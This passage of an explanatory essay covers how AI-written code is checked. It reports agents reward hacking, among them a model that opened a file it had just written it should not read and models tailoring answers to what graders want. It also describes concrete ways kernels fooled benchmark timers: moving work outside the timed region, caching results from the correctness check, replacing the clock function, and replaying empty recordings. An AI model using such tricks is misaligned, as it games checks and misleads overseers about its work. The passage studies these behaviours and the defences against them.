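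Agents can also help check specifications. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software in Lean, an agent may answer a task by proving that no program could meet the specification. This catches contradictory specifications, but not those that require too little, such as a rule that an empty list satisfies. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) therefore tests whether agents can turn an ordinary description of a problem into a faithful formal specification.

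For now, people make the final judgment about whether a program does what was wanted. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) predicts that deciding whether a specification captures what users want will become a defining human skill. This is easy for a sorting program, whose specification takes two lines. But a billing system's specification might run to hundreds of pages, and few shop owners could find a mistake in it.

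### Models as judges

When nobody has written tests or a specification, developers can ask a model to grade the work. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a model trains on its own grades. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems, judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and was then trained to write more answers like those it had accepted. This made its wrong answers more convincing to the judge but didn't make more of its answers right. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while the share that were right went from 21% to 20%.

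A judge can overstate the results only by accepting wrong answers, so the overstatement can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. Here that limit was 80 percentage points, and training brought the overstatement to 74. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. In a run where the model could reason, it started with 84% right, and the overstatement after training was only about nine points. The overstatement can therefore be largest on tasks that a model can barely do, which are also the tasks where it has most to learn.

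Even when Zhou required three judge models from different companies to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers. It was much simpler and more effective to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was given. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou merely told it to recompute the answer.

But a judge that has to solve the problem itself loses the advantage that checking is easier than solving. Its verdicts are only as good as its own answers, so the argument that an optimizer can't become better than its checker applies almost literally. In Zhou's training runs, this kind of judge kept the scores from being inflated but did not make the model noticeably more accurate.

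Zhou found the same pattern in code, without any training. A smaller model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and submitted the one it judged best. Its approval of the submitted programs exceeded their true success rate by 59 points, up from 20 when it wrote only one program per problem. The share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The larger judges did better when they first worked out their own solutions, but the smallest did worse because most of its solutions were wrong. All these models were small by current standards, and none of the judges could run the code, which would have exposed many of the mistakes.

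### How often agents cheat

*Reward hacking* means scoring well with the checker without doing what was wanted. An agent might look up an answer it was supposed to work out, or interfere with the software that grades it. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of how often agents do this across 25 test scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

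Even the lowest cheating rate matters if an agent works all day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because ordinary work gives agents many chances to cheat. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 500 chances a day would cheat about four times.

How often a model cheats depends heavily on the task, so its overall rate is a poor guide to how it will behave in a particular job. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten kinds of work, each with an opportunity to cheat, and found overall rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Rates were often much lower in software engineering, where cheating meant looking for the existing fix. GPT-6 Sol's rate was 72% overall but 0% in software engineering, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's was 75% overall but 5%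 in software engineering. In a chess task, changing one sentence of the instructions sharply reduced cheating.

These figures are also likely to miss some cheating. Phan and colleagues point out that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute treats its own results as lower bounds because the model it uses to search records of agents' work for cheating may overlook some cases. Confusion about the rules doesn't explain every case. In one *CheatBench* run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work, and opened the file in its next step.

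### What more training does

According to TechRadar, Gray Swan thinks that agents often pick up this habit in training, when they earn a reward for satisfying the checker whether or not they did the work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether this tendency grows with training. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one long run of reinforcement learning, without safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents claimed the reverse.

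In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise. The early version broke it 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. More reinforcement learning had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The researchers found a similar trend, of varying strength, in 14 coding tests on matters as trivial as which quotation marks to use.

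A model trained on a grader's scores may learn either to satisfy the grader or to do what its developers want. These two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so training can't distinguish them. They differ only where the grader is wrong or absent, and stronger models may be better at finding those cases.

The experiment used an old model without the safety training that products receive. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison suggests that developers can greatly reduce visible cheating. But Højmark and colleagues also show models recognizing a test and choosing the answer they predict its graders want, and a model that did this consistently would have a low cheating rate too.

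Developers could also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but training that rewards only the result doesn't ensure that this reasoning stays informative. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured how much cutting the reasoning short changed the answer. Training generally made the models more accurate, but on 19 of the 40 tasks the answer depended less on the written reasoning after training. Adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer corrected this without reducing accuracy.

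## Searching for faster programs with a fixed model

A model can produce better and better programs without any change to its weights. Software stores the programs the model writes, times them and prompts the model for improvements. When the goal is speed, the hardware sometimes sets a minimum running time, so researchers can estimate how much faster the programs could get.

### One round of evolutionary search

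Suppose a delivery company wants a program that packs parcels into as few vans as possible. Its first program puts each parcel into the first van with room, and needs 42 vans for a set of test parcels. An evolutionary search keeps this program in an *archive*, a store of the programs that have worked so far, and then repeats five steps:

1. Software chooses a program from the archive as the parent.
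2. It sends a language model the parent's code and score, often with a few other programs from the archive.
3. The model proposes a change, such as packing the largest parcels first.
4. A checker runs the new program, confirms that it overloads no van, and counts the vans.
5. If the program is valid, it goes into the archive with its score and a record of its parent.

A search that always chose the best program as the parent could get stuck. A program that takes account of the parcels' shapes might need 45 vans at first, because its rules are crude, and only 35 after several corrections. A search that discarded it at 45 would never reach the better version. Most systems therefore keep some weaker programs and sometimes return to them.

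Massalin's superoptimizer tried every short sequence of its permitted instructions. A language model proposes only changes that look sensible, so a search that uses one can handle programs thousands of lines long, but nobody knows which changes it has skipped.

### From AlphaDev to AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's AlphaDev, published in 2023, used reinforcement learning rather than a language model to learn to build sorting routines one machine instruction at a time. Its routine for sorting three numbers had 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. AlphaDev's routines went into a standard C++ library, where saving one instruction matters because sorting a long list can involve repeatedly sorting very short ones.

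FunSearch, from the same company and year, was an evolutionary search in which a fixed language model wrote single functions. AlphaEvolve followed in 2025 and can alter whole programs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes two Gemini models, a fast one that supplies many ideas and a stronger one that supplies fewer but better ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, where FunSearch needed millions. Ernest Davis, the critic of AlphaCode, calls this improvement remarkable and unexpected.

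AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, and a method that Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. A program can split larger matrices into 4×4 grids of blocks and use the same method to multiply the blocks, so the saving grows with size. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, the program splits five times and needs (48/49)⁵ as many multiplications as Strassen's method, or about 10% fewer.

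Google got more practical value from other results. A simple rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centers recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity on average. AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. That operation must have taken only about 5% of the training time, so no speedup to it could have saved much more than that.

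The company also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. For example, in 11 dimensions it fitted 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size, all touching it, which is one more than the previous record.

Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubts that the matrix result matters much. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications. He calculates that the new method needs between 50 and 144 multiplications for matrices of ordinary numbers, so Strassen's 49 is still better. He is also unsure how much the extra sphere matters to mathematicians, since the proven upper limit is 868, though he stresses that he is not an expert in these fields.

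His complaint about the evidence is harder to answer. DeepMind named the problems where AlphaEvolve set records but not the ones where it fell short, and it did not publish how many attempts, how much computing or how much human time the records took. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell how often a new user should expect it to succeed.

Davis also saw little reason to expect AlphaEvolve to help in any science other than mathematics, but that now looks wrong. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system improved a program for correcting errors in DNA sequencing, which cut mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also found circuits for a quantum computer with a tenth of the error of earlier ones, and reduced unnecessary data writes in Google's Spanner database by 20%. The company has again selected its successes to report. The method has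 spread to new subjects, but it still depends on a checker, since each of these tasks is scored automatically.

### How fast a kernel can be

Much of the recent work on program search concerns *kernels*, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor (GPU), such as multiplying two matrices. AI companies run the same few kernels constantly, and every generation of GPUs needs new ones.

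A GPU has to do the arithmetic and also move the numbers in and out of memory. If it can do both at once, the running time can't be less than the longer of the two:

t_sol = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second)

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices on an NVIDIA H100. The arithmetic takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. Reading both matrices once and writing the result once moves about 96 megabytes. An H100 can do at most about 989 trillion such operations and move at most about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. The arithmetic therefore takes at least 0.14 milliseconds and moving the data at least 0.03, so the lower bound on the running time is 0.14 milliseconds.

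Engineers call this bound the speed of light, but it is less absolute than the name suggests. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* that the real minimum is higher if the chip's fast memory can't hold all the numbers the kernel reuses, and lower if the kernel may use less precise arithmetic. The bound also assumes the 137 billion operations of the school method, so a kernel that used Strassen's method could in principle beat it.

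An estimated bound is still useful for deciding when to stop searching. Hari and colleagues used a scheduler that dropped a problem once its kernel was close to the bound or had stopped improving. This cut the text the models had to process by 19% to 43% and kept at least 95% of the speedup.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built a benchmark around such bounds at NVIDIA. It has 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models, and it scores a correct kernel by

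S = (t_b − t_sol) / ((t_k − t_sol) + (t_b − t_sol)),

where t_k is the kernel's running time, t_b is the time of a baseline program and t_sol is the bound. Suppose the baseline takes 10 milliseconds, the bound is 1 and the kernel takes 2.5. Then S = 9 / (1.5 + 9), or about 0.86. A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. A score of 0.86 sounds nearly perfect, but this kernel still takes two and a half times the minimum.

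Speedup alone would be an even worse measure of how much faster a program could get. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between the speedup of their agents' kernels and how far those kernels still were from the bound. A kernel could be ten times as fast as the original program and still take more than ten times as long as the bound.

### Amazon's CompoundingKernel

On November 11, 2026, an Amazon system held first place on all three of the benchmark's rankings that it had entered. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, describe it as four nested loops:

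- In the innermost loop, an agent receives one parent kernel and one direction to try. It edits, compiles and tests the code, and normally stops at its first correct kernel.
- In the second loop, a controller reads the problem's archive whenever there is room for another agent, and chooses a parent and a direction.
- In the third, other agents look for faults in the scaffold and repair them. People approve the repairs, which take effect at the next restart.
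- In the outermost, people decide which kernels to submit to the public site and when.

More than a thousand agent sessions ran at once. The controllers and the agents that wrote the kernels all used Claude Opus 5.5, which did not change during the run. The agents kept no memory of their own but could read the archive, which they could not edit. Only the evaluation software could add to it, and only after a kernel passed its tests on every input. The agents never received official scores or reference kernels, though Claude had been trained on public code and could search the web.

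The benchmark's site accepted a kernel as correct for each of the 235 problems. On the 209 problems in the three public rankings, Amazon's kernels were 4.40 times as fast as the baseline on average. Two were slower than the baseline, and 39 were at least ten times as fast.

The site estimates that kernels reaching the bound would be about 10 times as fast as the baseline on the two groups of ordinary problems and 38 times as fast on the low-precision group. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool that calculates the bounds, gives similar figures of 10.2 to 11.0 and 35.8. Amazon's kernels averaged 4.04 and 3.62 times the baseline speed on the ordinary groups and 9.19 times on the low-precision group. They therefore took roughly two and a half to three times the minimum time on ordinary problems and about four times the minimum on low-precision ones. The low-precision group still had the highest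 mean score, 0.91 against 0.82 for each of the others, because the formula compares the remaining gap with the gap at the start, which was much larger for that group.

Slower kernels often led to faster ones. On one low-precision problem, the controller assigned an agent to rewrite part of a kernel for the GPU's newest instructions, and the speed fell from 9.71 times the baseline to 1.52. The next agent fixed a memory problem and reached 7.10. A third combined the new part with the best kernel at the time and reached 13.97, and later descendants reached 27.36. The best kernel that did not descend from the slow one reached 24.87, so the detour gained about 10% in speed.

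### Early gains and a plateau

Most of the improvement came early. In each group of problems, between 73% and 85% of the total rise in score came in the first 15% of the running time. The first 2% of kernels tested produced 81% of the gain.

The score exaggerates this pattern, because it rises more slowly as a kernel gets faster. On a problem where a perfect kernel would be 38 times as fast as the baseline, a kernel 6.25 times as fast scores 0.88. Making that kernel more than four times as fast, or 27.36 times the baseline, raises the score only to 0.99. Qu and colleagues knew this, and for most of the run their agents maximized speedup instead.

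Some speedups also plateau, and when progress slows depends heavily on the problem. The kernel that ended with a speedup of 27.36 had already reached 25.36 about a third of the way through the run, so the remaining two-thirds added 8%. But on another problem, the best kernel became 2.65 times faster after the first 8% of the run.

The hardware bounds don't explain why progress slowed so far above them, unless many of them are out of reach in practice. Qu and colleagues think the rate of reliable measurements, rather than the number of agents, limited the scale. Early in the run, agents waited for GPUs that were only about 13% busy, because each agent reserved a GPU while a CPU was still compiling its code. After a restart that fixed this and several other faults, the same GPUs tested 3.6 times as many kernels per hour.

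An earlier experiment compared the controller with a simple formula for choosing parents. In equal time, the controller found the faster kernel on 35 of 38 problems. But it had made 2.4 times as many correct attempts, and at equal numbers of attempts, the formula was ahead on 23 of the 38. Claude's choice of parents was no better than the formula's, and the controller won because it kept the agents busier.

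This is good evidence that measurement limited the speed of the search, but weaker evidence about where the search would end. If the last 98% of the kernels brought only 19% of the gain, faster measurement should mostly make the search reach its plateau sooner. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their explanation by varying the number of agents.

The measurements have to be accurate as well as fast. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) lists ten measurement errors in 19 experiments, and each error led to a confident but wrong conclusion. One error made three correct kernels look wrong by a factor of 10¹¹, and two of the ten hid real improvements. The researchers caught four of the errors by running a hand-written kernel they knew to be good through the whole process.

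### Fast kernels that skip the work

A search that rewards short running times also rewards anything that makes them look short. When NVIDIA's own agents worked on the benchmark, Lin and colleagues rejected 14.5% of their submissions for reward hacking. Three kinds were common:

- Some kernels moved their work to a part of the GPU's schedule that the timer did not cover.
- Others computed the answer once, during the correctness check, and returned the stored copy whenever the timer was running.
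- A third group changed the test environment, for example by replacing the function that reads the clock.

In one subtle case, the program recorded a sequence of GPU operations and replayed it for each timing. The kernel did its work during the recording, so the output was right, but the recording was empty and took almost no time to replay. The benchmark now uses fresh inputs and new memory addresses in every round, checks that nobody has replaced the clock, and has a model read the code. People review any kernel proposed as a new baseline, because new tricks still appear.

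The speed bound is a more general defence because a kernel that beats it has probably skipped some of the work. Hari and colleagues flag any kernel that runs more than 10% faster than their bound. They found that reported speedups could have been up to 1.9 times too high without their checks for cheating.

Amazon's search found reward hacks too. For about a third of the run, kernels on the path to 27.36 timed several versions of themselves on first use and chose the fastest for each input size. Plenty of ordinary software does this, but Qu and colleagues decided it broke their rules. Removing the timing code reduced the speed by 6%, which the search recovered almost at once.

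Accidental faults are harder to find, because a wrong kernel usually returns plausible numbers. Half of Amazon's final kernels were longer than about 7,000 lines, so people could not read them as fast as the agents wrote them. Qu and colleagues instead checked them with automatic tests that used unusual sizes and extreme values. On one problem, the tests exposed a fault in a kernel that was 1.62 times as fast as the baseline, and the team replaced it with a correct one that was only about half as fast as the baseline. They could not formally prove the kernels correct because they found no tool that could handle the GPU's newest instructions.

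### Faster than what?

NVIDIA's agents also wrote the baseline for the 4.40 figure. They could use only PyTorch, a common library for AI, and standard Python packages, whereas Amazon's agents wrote low-level code for one particular GPU, so part of the 4.40 comes from the difference between these two ways of programming. The figure doesn't show that the kernels are better than an expert's.

*Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used a harder baseline, FlashInfer, a library written by human experts. The main task was to write a kernel for DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached at most 0.51 times FlashInfer's speed. After repeated failures, it had stopped trying to use the GPU's fastest matrix instructions and used the rest of its budget to refine a version with instructions that were easier to use.

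Cao and colleagues added a supervisor agent that studies why progress has stopped and reorganizes the team. It once appointed an agent to block any code that avoided the difficult instructions. Later it noticed that three teams in a row had overlooked a good recommendation in an older report, and appointed another agent to collect such findings in one document. With the same budget as Claude Code, the teams reached 0.74 times FlashInfer's speed. With a larger budget, they reached 1.21 times, and were faster than FlashInfer on 36 of 47 workloads. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.6, so Claude Code's plateau at 0.51 was probably not the limit of what the model could achieve.

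Whether the agents' kernel is faster than FlashInfer's depends on whether FlashInfer's planning time is included. FlashInfer plans its work before it runs the kernel, and in production it repeats the planning only when the workload changes. The agents' kernel is 21% faster if planning is included, but 4% slower if only the kernel is timed.

| Kernels | Compared with | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
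| Amazon, 235 problems | PyTorch's automatic optimizer | 11.2× |
| Amazon, 209 problems | NVIDIA's agent-written baseline | 4.40× |
| Evolving Agent Teams, one kernel | FlashInfer with planning | 1.21× |
| The same kernel | FlashInfer without planning | 0.96× |

(The first figure is somewhat flattering for another reason, since Amazon measured it on GPUs running at a higher clock speed than the benchmark's.)

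On another task, the teams' kernel was 4.06 times as fast as FlashInfer on average but slower on 37 of 100 workloads. Its largest gains were on small inputs, where FlashInfer spent most of its time on preparation.

A company that runs an AI model cares most about the speed of the whole system, where the gains are much smaller. *FastKernels* (2026) tested agents' kernels inside complete AI models. Single kernels had speedups of up to 6.6 times, but the speedup for the whole model was at most 1.25 times, and only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes. Amazon's team has not yet run this test but also expects a smaller gain for the whole system, because production systems already use well-tuned kernels.

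### What the search actually changes

A rising score could mean that the search has found new methods or adjusted old ones. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined the full records of 121 searches, each 100 rounds long. The searches used four published systems and five models on 16 tasks, six in mathematics and ten from AtCoder's heuristic contests.

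About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted from the same family of programs, typically about five rounds earlier. The share grew over time in 118 of the 121 searches. Some of this is probably harmless, since restoring a line after a failed experiment makes sense and some short lines would recur by chance. But the repetition also suggests that the systems use part of their budget to retry what they have already rejected.

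The most common change was adjusting a constant, such as the number of attempts a program makes before stopping. Changes to overall design were rarer but more likely to raise the score. To measure how much the constants mattered, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of searches on the mathematical tasks and used an ordinary optimizer to adjust only their constants, with 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the entire search. In one case it scored 0.886, compared with 0.521 for the full search.

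Some gains on the contest problems disappeared on new inputs. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems tested, meaning their scores rose on the public inputs while their results got worse on AtCoder's hidden ones. On one problem, both systems' public scores rose, but one gained about 1,600 rating points on the hidden inputs and the other lost about as many.

These searches were short and used models weaker than Claude Opus 5.5, so the proportions may differ in a run like Amazon's. AlphaEvolve was not among the four systems.

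### What counts as a new algorithm?

An algorithm is a method that many different programs can use. Changing a constant from 50 to 80 doesn't change the method. Most kernel improvements are harder to classify. A kernel may do the same multiplications in a different order that keeps the numbers in memory closer to the processor. Finding that order can take ingenuity, but a mathematician would call the result a better implementation of an old algorithm.

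The method with 48 multiplications is new by almost any standard. Anyone can verify it algebraically for all 4×4 matrices, so it can't be overfitted to test inputs. Used repeatedly, it multiplies n×n matrices in about n^2.792 steps, against n^2.807 for Strassen's method, so the work grows more slowly with size. As Davis notes, mathematicians already know methods that take about n^2.37 steps, although those are useless in practice. AlphaEvolve's method is also useless for most purposes, but its less striking rule for assigning jobs saves Google a great deal of computing.

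Hari and colleagues found that one benchmark problem required a matrix multiplication followed by several other operations that, by an oversight, always turned the result into zero. Models often wrote kernels that skipped the multiplication and filled the output with zeros. These kernels are correct for every input, and spotting the shortcut takes some mathematical insight, but Hari and colleagues removed the problem from their tests because it was not meant to measure how fast a kernel can write zeros.

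For less clear-cut cases, a reasonable test is whether the new program still outperforms the old one after someone tunes the constants in both, and whether it does so on inputs the search didn't use. Many of the late gains that Pelleriti and colleagues studied would fail the first part of this test. Applying the test to Google's rule for assigning jobs would require the earlier programs and the workloads as well as the rule.

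A new method found this way doesn't automatically carry over to other problems. In Amazon's run, agents could read only their own search's archive, so they could not look up what had worked on other problems.

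## What trial and error adds to learning from human code

Amazon's search did not make Claude better at writing kernels, because it never changed Claude's weights. Training does change a model's weights, usually first through imitation of existing text and code and then through reinforcement learning. People wrote most of the code that models imitate, and a common argument is that a model therefore can never program better than people do.

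### The argument from imitation

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training on human code rewards a model only for predicting what the author wrote next.
2. A model that did this perfectly would write code just as its authors do, mistakes included.
3. Code from a mixture of authors is, on average, no better than code from the best of them.
4. So a model trained on human code can't write better code than its best author.

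*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves the third premise for a simplified case in which all the authors work on the same tasks and contribute equally. The model's score is then the average of the authors' scores, which can't be higher than the best author's score.

The proof applies only to a model that writes each version of a program as often as people do. Take a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that century years such as 1900 must be divisible by 400. Suppose 60% of authors get this right, 20% forget that 1900 was not a leap year, and 20% forget that 2000 was. A model that imitated them perfectly would be right 60% of the time, but a model that always wrote the most common version would be right every time.

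Developers can get close to this by lowering the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how often it picks a less likely next piece of text. At a temperature near zero, it nearly always picks the most likely one, which works like a majority vote among the authors. This helps only if authors make different mistakes. If 60% of them forgot about 1900, the model would make that mistake nearly every time.

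Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000 and another from players rated up to 1300, yet both played at about 1500 at a temperature near zero. A third model learned from players rated up to 1500 and did not surpass those players, which the researchers attribute to less variety in its data. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. This fits their explanation that a weak player often plays sensibly until one serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

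Imitation can also pool knowledge. If one author knows databases and another knows graphics, a model that has learned from both can beat each of them on a test that covers both subjects. So the second premise doesn't describe models as people use them, and imitation alone can take a model past many of the authors it learned from. It is much less likely to take a model past the best ones, because if one author in a thousand knows a faster method, a majority vote discards it.

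### Rewarding results

With reinforcement learning, the first premise no longer holds. A checker that tests the leap-year function on 1900, 2000 and 2023 gives full marks to any version that gets them right, whether or not a person would have written it. Even if 99% of authors made the same mistake, training could favor the version that the other 1% wrote. OpenAI's system at the 2026 AtCoder finals, which was built on a model with this kind of training, solved two problems that no human finalist solved.

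But a checker can reward only programs that the model writes. A more careful version of the argument is therefore that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what its base model already writes occasionally.

Researchers test whether training gives a model new solutions by measuring pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time already has a pass@100 of about 63%. Training that raises its success rate from 1% to 50% makes the model far more useful, but the model is only producing more often a solution it could already find.

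Training can raise a model's success rate on single attempts while reducing the number of problems it ever solves, even with many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 1%, and after training it solves A in 90% and never solves B. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) rises from 5.5% to 45%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100) falls from about 82% to 50%.

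### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, code and questions about images. With one attempt per problem, models did better after reinforcement learning than before it. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the earlier versions caught up and then went ahead. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

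For code, Yue and colleagues compared two trained models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, with the models their developers had started from. Those starting models had already had some training beyond that of a pure base model. The results followed the same pattern as in mathematics. Luck is a less likely explanation for the code results, because a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning but will hardly ever pass a full set of tests by guessing. To check for lucky guesses in mathematics, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and it had at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

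The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that it could have written them itself. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one, did increase the number of problems the model could solve, even when it was allowed many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore describe a limit of reinforcement learning as developers practised it in 2025, and suggest that training for longer or having the model work in many steps with tools might overcome it.

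In a larger test on code, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 coding problems, then gave it 1,024 attempts at each of 377 problems from programming contests. Training raised its pass@1 from 19.7% to 31.6% but lowered its pass@1024 from 63.1% to 60.5%. The trained model solved 12 problems that the base model never solved, and failed every attempt at 22 that the base model had solved.

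One of the lost problems asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Going through every pair takes about 5 billion steps. A program that sorts the numbers first can work out how often each one is added or subtracted, and then needs only a single pass. The base model solved this problem in 375 of its 1,024 attempts. After training, all 1,024 programs were too slow. Training rewarded each program for the share of ten tests it passed, so a slow program that handled the small tests could still earn part of the reward. This may have encouraged slow methods.

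Training does not always narrow a model's range. When Cheng and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics alone, its pass@1024 on the coding problems rose slightly, to 63.7%. They also compared 16 answers per question from this model with 16 from the base model. The trained model used fewer methods per question, 2.66 on average against 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a method absent from the base model's 16. On one coding question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. The base model might also have found the faster method with more attempts.

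### More reliable steps

A model can improve a great deal by becoming more reliable at things it can already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task takes five independent steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes the task with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. At 70% per step, the probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%, roughly 70 times as high.

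The test used invented algebra, not code. In one of four systems, letters stand for the numbers 0 to 25, and a model has to add groups of three, so that A, C, Z plus B, B, C gives B, D, B. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families practised only single operations and then attempted chains of two to five. Before training, there were problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts. After training, it solved 22.6% of these at least 12.5% of the time, and its average success rate on that 22.6% was 60%.

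This contradicts Yue and colleagues less than it seems to. A model with a 0.24% chance of success on each attempt has about a 27% chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts, but a 91% chance within 1,000. The model could probably solve some of the problems that looked impossible, but only very rarely. Both papers are consistent with training making existing skills more reliable, and they differ mainly over whether to call the result new. For long programs this distinction matters little in practice, because the chance that the whole program works rises steeply with the reliability of each part.

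However, Wang and colleagues found that the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had already mastered, because the training rewarded the average result.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's text has to change to produce the gain from reinforcement learning. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and 120 problems, none involving code, from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model answer the problems again, but used the trained model's top choice for the next piece of text wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain.

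Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain from training. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before it checks its work, but inserting "Wait" by simple rules made the base model worse. Training evidently improved the model's choice of when to check, along with many less noticeable word choices.

With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4% and the hybrid 67.5%. The hybrid combines the trained model's choices with more of the base model's variety, so those choices can be useful even when the trained model alone solves no more problems than the base model. However, the hybrid's lead over the base model is within the margin of error, and the hybrid has to run both models at every step. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also say their findings don't show that reinforcement learning creates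 lines of reasoning the base model lacks.

### Problems that a model never solves

Plain reinforcement learning has an obvious weakness on the hardest problems, because a group of attempts that all fail leaves the weights unchanged.

A model can fail to learn from a problem even when the problem isn't impossible. In the five-step example, a model with a 0.24% chance of success will solve the problem at least once in only about 4% of groups of 16 attempts, and it learns nothing from the other 96%. If practice on single steps raises its chance to 17%, about 95% of the groups contain a success. This is the reason for using a *curriculum*, a planned order of training problems in which easier ones prepare the model for harder ones.

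Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, built a curriculum around what each model could already do. They worked with five models of 7 to 8 billion weights, on mathematics only, and repeated three steps three times:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each problem, which shows which problems it solves easily, rarely or never.
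2. A teacher model writes worked solutions to 20 problems near the edge of its ability, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. The model practises by reinforcement learning on problems that are hard for it but include enough that it can sometimes solve.

The share of test problems that the models solved within 256 attempts rose on average from 49.0% to 58.8%, compared with 48.5% after plain reinforcement learning. Summed over the five models, the number of unsolved problems fell from 538 to 350. The models solved 226 of the original 538, so they must have failed on 38 others that they could solve before.

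Some of this improvement may come from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model widens the range of problems a model can solve. The starting scores were also surprisingly low. The Qwen3-8B model that Cai and colleagues used solved 23% of the 2024 AIME problems and 12% of the 2025 ones within 256 attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured 68% for the base version of that model on four years of the same contest. Differences in test conditions may have lowered the starting scores, and training may partly have taught the models to cope with those conditions.

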